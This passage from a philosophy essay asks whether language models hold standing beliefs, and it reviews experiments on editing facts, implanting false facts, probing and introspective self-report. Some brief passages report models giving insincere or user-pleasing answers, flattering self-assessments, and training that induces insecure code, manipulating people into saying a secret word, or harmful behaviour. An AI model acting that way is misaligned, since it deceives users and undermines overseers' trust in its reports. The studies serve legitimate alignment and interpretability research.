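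She might also mean that derived contents have no causal effects, which would fit what she told Woodward about their psychological role. They could still matter to rationality, just as a banknote's value affects whether you have paid your bill but not how a counting machine moves the note. An example in Smithies's *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction* supports this separation. Karl feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse, but the conviction has no effect on him, so he is not anxious and does not call the police. Smithies argues that Karl is irrational partly *because* he is unmoved, so his conviction must be subject to rational standards even though it causes nothing. Karl's conviction is conscious, though, so the example does not show that the same is true of contents a person merely ascribes to herself.

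The two claims conflict only if "no theoretical weight" means that derived contents explain nothing. Explaining why Connie was reasonable and Connie* was not is theoretical work, even if it is not psychology. Mendelovici could avoid the conflict by saying only that these contents are part of how we think of ourselves as rational. She suggests something like this at the end of her paper, where she says that beliefs "matter because they matter to us". But then she would no longer have explained why Connie's departure was reasonable, rather than merely seeming so to Connie.

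So Mendelovici should say that derived contents have normative significance but no causal role. This is consistent, but it makes the details of her definition more important. Smithies thinks young children can have justified beliefs even if they cannot think about their own experiences, but on Mendelovici's stricter definition, such children seem to have no standing beliefs to justify.

The definition also has to allow for people with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose Ana believes that tomorrow is Sunday, that no trains run before nine on Sundays, and that her train tomorrow leaves at eight. She would accept each of these if asked separately, but if she considered them together, she would notice the conflict and give one up. If "sufficient reflection" includes considering them together, she never believed all three, so she was never inconsistent. Mendelovici says her view easily allows for irrational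 people, but for that she needs a kind of reflection that stops before Ana notices the conflict.

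## Whether knowledge stored in a neural network counts as belief

A toddler probably has experiences but may be unable to ascribe beliefs to herself. A language model such as ChatGPT readily produces the sentence "I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but on the usual view it has no experiences. Mendelovici mentions artificial intelligences only briefly, allowing that they, like insects, may have her three belief-like states, though perhaps not beliefs in her sense. Other theories of standing belief have different implications, which depend partly on what such a system stores.

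### What the weights are

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it predicts from the text it receives. At the smallest scale, the program multiplies each of several incoming numbers by a weight and adds the results. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 5 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is −4. Changing a weight changes how much the corresponding incoming number affects the total.

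Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe the process on a larger scale. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the program turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer adds information from earlier words to each word's list, so the list for "Tower" comes to reflect that "Eiffel" came before it. A further calculation in the layer then refines each list. The program uses the final list for the last word to give every possible next word a probability, which is high for "Paris" and very low for "banana".

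The weights acquire this ability in training. The program predicts the next word in an enormous number of existing texts, many of which mention where the tower is, and an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the correct words become more probable. The finished weights are only numbers and contain no sentence about the tower, and many of the same numbers also help to produce answers about cheese or Napoleon. But together they reliably produce the answer "Paris" to questions about the tower's location. We can call this stored network knowledge, meaning information in the weights that the network can use to produce correct answers. We use the term without assuming that the network knows or believes anything.

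A running model also calculates temporary numbers, called activations, for each prompt. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies the distinction between standing and occurrent attitudes to networks. Standing attitudes would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. His example of a standing belief is his own belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even when asleep.

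### Verdicts on three cases

Suppose a model's weights are on a disk in a drawer. Someone then loads them onto a computer and asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model answers "Paris". When she asks whether it really thinks so, it prints "I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

The table assumes the system is not conscious and could not become so. Most of these theories were developed to explain people, so the entries are what each theory seems to imply about such a system.

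| View | Weights on a disk | Answering "Paris" | Printing "I believe that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain eliminativism | No belief or content | No belief or content | No belief or content |
| Self-ascriptivism | No belief; content only for people who ascribe it | No belief, but perhaps belief-like states; content only for people who ascribe it | The same, because the sentence is not a self-ascription |
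| Searle's view | No belief or original content | No belief or original content | No belief or original content |
| Kriegel's interpreter | Perhaps derived content | Derived content, if beliefs and desires make best sense of the system | The same, with the report as further evidence |
| Dispositionalism | Probably no belief | In between | In between |
| Inner representation | Perhaps stored content, but no belief | Belief, if a state with the right content plays the right role | The same, whether or not the report is accurate |

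Plain eliminativists think that neither Ana's standing belief nor the disk has any content, but they can still distinguish Ana from the network. Strawson, for example, counts Ana as a believer because she is disposed to think consciously that the tower is in Paris, whereas the network is disposed only to produce the words. So although he thinks a belief can lack content, he need not accept that a machine without conscious thoughts can have beliefs.

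Kriegel's row is more surprising. He holds that all intentionality comes from consciousness, yet on his theory a machine without consciousness can have content, because the relevant consciousness is the ideal interpreter's. The interpreter would know that the machine is not conscious, but Kriegel also lets the interpreter ascribe contents to unconscious processes in people. Pautz explains belief by interpretation too, but he would reach the opposite verdict, because if the machine has no experiences, nothing would rule out interpreting all its answers as being about numbers.

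A model meets only some of the dispositionalist's conditions. It can infer that the tower is in France, and a model with access to a booking website might book a train to Paris for a user who wants to climb the tower. But it would not feel surprised by a photograph of the tower next to the Colosseum. Chalmers suggests that Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between belief may also suit questions on which a model's answer varies with the wording. The tower's location is probably not such a question, so the main reason to call this case in-between is that the model lacks the relevant experiences.

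On the inner-representation view, the disk may hold content but does not hold beliefs, because nothing on it is affecting reasoning or behaviour. When the model runs, we must also ask which of its states could be the belief. Fodor's version requires an inner sentence, and the weights do not seem to contain one. Chalmers points out that a system could have beliefs without a language of thought, and many who accept inner representations would agree.

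Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. They are responding to an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that people believe something only if they can change their minds in response to strong evidence against it. Once training is over, nothing a user tells the model changes its weights. But the model can respond to evidence during a conversation, because what the user writes affects its activations. If Helton is right, the activations might meet a condition for belief that the weights don't. This would be the reverse of Ana's situation at the sink, where she has a standing belief about the tower but no occurrent thought about it.

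### The case for AI beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers place on representation, leaving aside theories based on consciousness. Models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect the models' output. These states seem to combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the relations between them can mirror relations between the things they concern. Training selects for states that improve the model's predictions, much as evolution selects for useful traits.

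One objection is that a model trained only on text has never had any contact with the tower. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the tower can affect the model indirectly, through what people write about it. Most of us are connected to distant places in the same way. Another objection is that training rewards the model only for predicting words. But representing the world may be a good way to predict words, as it would be for someone trying to guess the next line of a physics textbook.

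Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence of representation in language models, but they leave the question of belief open. They think belief also requires fairly stable dispositions to act. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, which makes it harder to attribute a single set of goals and beliefs to the model. On the other hand, programming agents built on these models break a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a particular file contains a fault.

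Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory (PIT) can accept all of this evidence and still deny that the states have content, but they may have reason to use something like the language of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers has defended moderate PIT or something close to it. Yet he argues that we will need to explain AI systems by what he calls "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. On his view, even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

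Mendelovici could accept much of this, because she allows a deflationary sense of "representation" for states that track things or play the right functional role. But critics can use this concession against her, as they could in the case of the toddler who goes to the biscuit cupboard. If an AI agent buys a ticket to Paris for a user who wants to see the Eiffel Tower, the state that makes it buy the ticket may be much like the state that would make Ana buy her own. If so, Mendelovici would again be reserving "belief" for something extra that plays no part in the purchase.

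Mendelovici's best reply is that we also use beliefs to assess whether people are rational. If Ana believed that the tower was in Paris but bought a ticket to Rome to see it, she would be irrational. If a non-conscious agent did the same, Mendelovici could say that it had malfunctioned, like a calculator with a stuck key. That is easier to accept about a calculator than about an agent that can explain its plan, notice the mistake and ask for a refund.

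### What the network represents for its users

Self-ascriptivism allows the network to have derived content, but only for people who ascribe it. If Ana takes a model's stored state to mean that the tower is in Paris, it has that content for Ana. Similarly, the pen in Mendelovici's example stands for a long-haired stranger only for Mendelovici and those who go along with her.

Suppose another user, who knows that Paris, Texas, has a small replica of the Eiffel Tower, takes the same state to be about the replica. The state then means something different for her. Neither user makes the state mean anything for the network, just as Mendelovici does not give her pen a view about anyone's hair. If engineers altered the weights so that the model answered "Rome", the answer would be false by the public meaning of the words and could mislead Ana, but the network would not have a false belief.

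Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words have public meaning. Grindrod argues that they are meaningful because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, even if Grindrod is right, this does not show that the model has any mental properties. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models cannot have these intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein note that denying models such intentions is already a claim about their psychology, so it is not a neutral starting point for asking whether they have one.

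Self-ascriptivists can stay out of this dispute, because a meaningful sentence about oneself need not be a self-ascription. A T-shirt can meaningfully read "I love Paris" without loving Paris. On Mendelovici's view, people ascribe beliefs to themselves by being disposed to have certain conscious thoughts, which get their contents from experience. A non-conscious network has no such thoughts. If its printed words had to get their content for the network from a further ascription by the network, that ascription would need content too, which would restart the regress that experience was meant to stop.

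The T-shirt comparison is unfair in one way, because what a model prints about itself may depend on what it has stored. It may print "I believe" about the tower and "I don't know" about Ana's shoe size. Such reports could be good evidence about the network. But they would be self-ascriptions only if their functional role could give them content for the network, and Mendelovici denies that functional roles can do this even in people. Her verdict about the printed sentence therefore depends on the phenomenal intentionality theory as well as on self-ascriptivism. Someone who accepted self-ascriptivism but thought functional roles were enough for content might conclude that some language models already have beliefs.

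### If the system is conscious

Suppose instead that a model is conscious while it runs. Not every kind of experience would be enough for it to have a belief about the tower. If it only ever felt a faint warmth, it could not consciously represent the tower or anything that would let it pick the tower out.

A model that was conscious only of words might still have standing beliefs about the world. Chalmers asks whether language models have attitudes mainly about words or also about the world. On Mendelovici's view, a conscious model could mean whatever people call "the Eiffel Tower", just as a patient can mean by "arthritis" whatever her doctor means by it. The model would need to be able to consciously represent people and what they call things. If it was also disposed to accept that it believes this thing is in Paris, it would have a standing belief that the tower is in Paris.

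Strawson and Searle would also have to change their verdicts if the model were disposed to have the right conscious thought. Strawson would say the model has a belief without content, and Searle would say it has a belief with derived content. But none of them should treat the printed sentence as proof, because the model might print "I believe that the tower is in Paris" while its experiences, if any, were about something else.

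It would be hard to find out whether any of this is true. Chalmers thinks working out what a system is conscious of would be harder than working out its generalized attitudes, and would probably require a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experience. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on whether models can detect their own internal states, but adds that the results do not directly address whether the models have experiences.

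### Sleeping people and stored weights

If a sleeping person can have beliefs without being conscious, it may seem arbitrary to deny them to a network for lacking consciousness. One could argue as follows:

1. Ana believes in dreamless sleep that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. She is not conscious at the time, so standing beliefs do not require consciousness.
3. What she keeps while asleep is stored information that she can use to answer questions, and a network keeps this too.
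4. Therefore, a network can have standing beliefs.

The argument's second step infers too much from Ana's case. The case shows that a standing belief does not require consciousness at the time, but it could still require a capacity for conscious thought. Similarly, a retired teacher need not be teaching now but must have taught before. Strawson, Searle and Mendelovici all explain Ana's belief in terms of conscious thoughts she is disposed to have. A network that could never be conscious has no such disposition, however much information it stores.

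The third step assumes that Ana's belief is just the stored information, which these philosophers deny. The comparison with Ben, who has never heard of the tower, showed that something about the tower stays in Ana's brain overnight. The same comparison works for two networks, one trained on texts about the tower and one on texts that never mention it. Even when both are switched off, only the first has weights that would produce the right answer. The first network resembles Ana in this respect, but it may still lack whatever else belief requires.

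A functionalist will reply that nothing else is required. For Armstrong, a belief is a state apt to cause certain behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the state could also lead to conscious thoughts. The appeal to Ana's capacity shows only that we can attribute beliefs to sleepers without having to attribute them to networks, which does not refute Armstrong.

The reply is less helpful if running the weights would produce a conscious system, because a disk in a drawer might then seem comparable to a sleeping person. But Ana is the same person when she wakes, whereas the disk has to become part of a working computer before anything can think. It is more like the still unconnected hard disk that Strawson imagined surgeons implanting under someone's ribs. And if loading the weights gives the computer a new disposition, we should not attribute that disposition to the disk beforehand.

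### One set of weights, many characters

A model asked to play a Parisian in 1880 may say that the Eiffel Tower does not exist, because nobody has built it yet. In another conversation at the same moment, the same weights may help produce the answer that the tower is in Paris. Ana ascribes her standing beliefs to herself as a whole, but it is not obvious what the corresponding whole would be for a neural network.

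Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that Chalmers considers for what an LLM interlocutor is: the model, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" of the model that may be spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation. Chalmers favours threads. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar suggestion in reply to the worry that models are too inconsistent to have beliefs. If each session produces a separate agent, different answers in different sessions need not count against any one agent having stable beliefs. They also mention the possibility that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, guides the answers in all the sessions, and that some of those answers are insincere.

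Different machines may handle different parts of one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) report in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that Jonathan Birch thinks this rules out a single entity with a mind that could be the character the user seems to be talking to. They reject his conclusion and argue that characters could have minds. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Chalmers compares such cases to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart and keeps the shopper's items even though it may depend on computers around the world. This is a good reason to think that one thing can persist across several machines. But self-ascription seems to require a point of view, which a shopping cart does not need.

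If nothing in the system is conscious, a defender of the phenomenal intentionality theory may say that it has no self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Ludwig that nothing determines who a non-conscious state belongs to unless the state is a disposition to produce the right sort of conscious state. Ana's memory of the tower is hers because she is the one who would have the conscious thought it produces. The weights of a system without consciousness would not belong to any subject in this way, however many characters they supported.

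If the system is conscious, self-ascriptivists should look for whatever has the experiences and would accept the contents as its own. This might be the thread, which could then resemble an actor. A woman playing a Parisian of 1880 still believes that the Eiffel Tower exists while she denies it on stage, because she would accept this belief as her own if she stepped out of the role. But the character itself may be conscious, with no actor behind it, and it might then really believe that there is no tower. The same weights could support both this character and one that believes in the tower, so it would be a mistake to credit the weights themselves with either belief.

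This gives another reason to doubt that weights on a disk are like a sleeping person. If the believer would be a thread or a character, weights that nobody has ever run do not yet have a believer who could be asleep. A conversation paused between two messages is more like a sleeping person. Nothing is running, but the weights and the text so far largely determine how the conversation would continue. If the thread was conscious during its last reply and would be conscious again during the next, a self-ascriptivist who says that Ana keeps her beliefs overnight has some reason to say that the thread keeps its beliefs until the user writes back.

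## What experiments show about stored knowledge and self-report in language models

Strawson, Searle and Mendelovici explain belief partly by conscious thoughts the believer is disposed to have. Nobody knows how to test whether a language model is disposed to have such thoughts. Other accounts set conditions researchers can test. Fodor requires a stored state with the right content and the right effects on reasoning, and Schwitzgebel requires a suitable range of dispositions. Researchers can also check whether a model's reports about itself are accurate, although on Mendelovici's view accuracy would not make them self-ascriptions.

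### Finding and changing a stored fact

If a model has something like Fodor's inner sentences, we might hope to find one and rewrite it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this with GPT-2 XL, which is very small by current standards. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". They recorded the model's activations for sentences like this, then ran the model again with random noise added to the subject's name. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one of the original activations. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

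Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers work rather like a lookup table that retrieves a thing's properties from its name. They then calculated a small change to one layer's weights that would make "Space Needle" retrieve "Paris". On a standard test of 10,000 such edits, the model produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

Such an edit looks like rewriting an inner sentence, but its success is poor evidence that the researchers found where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later reported that the choice of layer helps to predict how well an edit will work, but that knowing where tracing had located the fact explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. An edit could therefore change the model's answer without changing the place where the fact is stored.

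A belief should also have consequences for other beliefs. If Ana came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, she would conclude that it was in Italy, but she would still think it was made of iron. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether edits spread in this way. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. On average, about 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did, but about 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. Their own method improved on both counts by at least 7 per cent. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), which covers 11,427 facts, reports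 that an edit can also disturb facts in quite different subjects.

Some edits do not even preserve the meaning of the new sentence. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives an example in which a model edited with a sentence of the form "X is not Y" then completed "X is" with "Y". An inner sentence that did not distinguish "is" from "is not" could hardly play the role Fodor gave inner sentences in explaining belief.

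These failures count against the editing methods more than against stored beliefs. If a clumsy surgeon made Ana say "Rome" whenever anyone mentioned the tower, we would not conclude that she had never believed it was in Paris. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems for the field, some of which concern the assumption that language models have beliefs to edit. A more revealing test may be to teach a model something through text, the way it learned everything else, and see what it does.

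### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept each of 24 false facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the model's weights directly, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true.

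Their tests are in line with Schwitzgebel's account of belief, because they looked for effects well beyond repeating the fact. For example, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged it by telling it that its training had included something false or by having another model argue with it for four turns. Direct editing did badly throughout. The persuasive prompt affected the model's work, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. After training on the documents, the model usually both used the false fact and defended it.

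The training was less effective for claims that contradicted basic science. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and the model used the law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel could say that this is an in-between case, and that there is no further fact about what the model really believes.

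Slocum and colleagues looked for such a fact inside the model by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. In most cases, the probes classed the implanted falsehood as true and the correct claim as false. But they did the same when the model had only read the persuasive prompt, even though the model then often abandoned the claim under pressure. So a state that a probe classes as "true" can be less stable than we expect a belief to be.

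In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might have picked up on that.

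Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe new false facts without retraining it for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, placing a tag containing the relevant fact before each document. They then put an unfamiliar false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the original model did so 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. But the unfamiliar facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave in to objections more readily than models trained on a single fact.

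This model has the disposition only while the fact is in the prompt. Its weights make it rely on the tag but do not store the fact. So even wide-ranging, consistent behaviour does not show that the weights contain a matching item, though Fodor could look for one in the activations.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. This raised some of its scores, but they acknowledge that it also made the scores harder to trust, because they were now training the model on much the same thing they were measuring. They use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes.

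### Facts on the tip of the tongue

A model might also store a fact that it cannot state, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three models with seven to nine billion weights. They asked roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer scored higher. The scores came either from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations.

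One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B was much more likely to answer "BMW" than "Volvo". Its output probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly and gave the highest score to "Volvo Buses", an answer Gemma had not produced in 1,000 attempts. Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method, with the gap ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

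It is unclear whether the probe's success reflects knowledge in the model, since Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on answers they had already marked as right or wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the usual set-up, ten simple features of the visible answer can do as well as a probe or better. It does find some hidden information in a more controlled task, tracking an ant's moves on a grid, but only when the path is short enough for the model to follow in part.

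Even if the activations do contain the answer, it does not meet Fodor's condition if only a researcher's probe can use it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measure stored knowledge without probes. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if it can answer four differently worded questions about it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of them, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without first writing out some reasoning.

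Many failures depended on the direction of the question. A model may say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig at that club. Yet models were no worse at recognising the answers to reversed questions when these were multiple-choice. Recall in these models depends on the prompt, as Frise said it does in people, so anyone who explains belief by dispositions must say which prompts count.

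In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. The researchers tested whether a fact was encoded before they let the model reason, so they could distinguish recalling it from working it out. Mendelovici's "sufficient reflection" does not make this distinction. A self-ascriptivist could adopt it, but then what is stored would partly determine what a person believes, which she wanted self-ascription to do.

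The test for encoding also has a weakness, because a model may complete a passage by rote, just as someone may be able to finish a line of a song without understanding it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that supplies only the first fragment of the answer and compares its effect with that of wrong beginnings that are equally likely and of the same type.

### One degree of belief behind many answers

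The experiments so far mostly test whether a model has a particular fact. We can also ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, which is closer to how Kriegel and Pautz think about belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

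They assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their model was:

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each kind of decision has its own α and β. Because β must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

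This worked well for the most capable models, where the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of responses in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The strongest models also used roughly the right thresholds. A bet that wins two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above one third, and these models switched from refusing to accepting near that point. Weaker models were less predictable, and often accepted only at better odds when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

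A sceptic can accept all of this, as Smolin and Wilder say. Mendelovici would presumably call the result a folk-psychological-belief, and Pautz would still ask whether the model has experiences. The experiment also has little to do with standing beliefs, since the model forms its opinion of each patient or player when it reads the prompt.

For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability many times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. So two conversations that begin with the same weights and the same question can lead to different probabilities, which gives some support to Chalmers's preference for threads as what would be the believer.

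### Models describing their own behaviour

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe habits they acquired in training, even though nobody trained them to describe themselves. For instance, a model that has learned to prefer risky gambles may say that it prefers risk to safety. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the Betley team's three experiments using very small changes to a single layer. The model trained on gambles described itself correctly every time, and a model trained to write insecure code did so 85 per cent of the time. Models trained to trick people into saying a secret word described themselves correctly 56 or 66 per cent of the time, depending on the word.

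Adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations had nearly the same effect as the training. The patterns for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated, so they showed no sign of a general ability to observe oneself. Perhaps the same small change makes the model both choose gambles and print "risk". If a drug made Ana reckless and also made her say "I am reckless", her remark would be true, but not because she had noticed anything about herself.

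Language models' self-reports can change along with their behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully and then trained the behaviour out of them. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.

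It is harder to show that a model knows something about itself that others do not. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicts that behaviour better than another model trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no such advantage without special training. They tested 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when someone objected, and asked the model to predict that rate for different subjects.

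The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But they did just as well, at 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was predicting.

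This need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder, who found that what capable models say predicts what they do. In their experiment, a single stated probability carried over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other responses combined, but the question was about a patient or a player, not about the model. Similarly, Ana can tell a friend whether she thinks the tower is in Paris by considering the tower, but she might still be a poor judge of how easily she gives in during arguments.

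Giving a probability that a player is the werewolf is like accepting a content, as in the looser version of Mendelovici's definition. Describing oneself is closer to the stricter version, and current models are much worse at it. However, Blandfort and Pawar asked about conduct rather than belief.

### Reports of injected thoughts

Researchers can check a report against an internal state only if they know what the state is. Anthropic created the state itself in the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It mentioned the injection before it had written anything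 that could have given it a clue. Even with the best settings, it succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time.

Anthropic counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. This last condition is the closest of the four to self-ascription, and the experiments offer only indirect evidence for it.

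In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. When a concept was injected at the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 54 per cent of its coherent replies. It reported none in 30 trials without injection. But it named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. Injection also produced some plainly false reports. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

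Training strongly affects these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that before its later training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The trained version made no false claims but noticed few injections. When the researchers suppressed its learned tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, with false claims in 7 per cent of control trials. Training may therefore shape a model's denial that it has noticed anything as much as its claim that it has.

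*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount models' reports of experience. Models learn from human writing that is full of such reports, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. A model's ability to detect an injected pattern does not solve this problem, because a system could detect changes in its own processing without experiencing anything. Nor is an accurate self-report enough to show introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that in one test, a model's apparent advantage in reporting on itself came largely from its similarity to the models that researchers had compared it with.

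Another Anthropic experiment tested when Claude accepts an output as its own. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. So something in the model's earlier states affects which outputs it accepts as its own, and researchers can change that without the model reporting anything wrong.

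Anthropic would call that second answer a mistake because the researchers, not Claude, chose the word. Tests like this need a fact about the model's states that is independent of its self-reports, and Mendelovici denies that such facts determine what a subject derivatively represents. On her view, if Qwen were conscious and, after enough reflection, still took itself to be thinking about an apple, it would represent an apple for itself, even if the researchers had injected the concept of bread.
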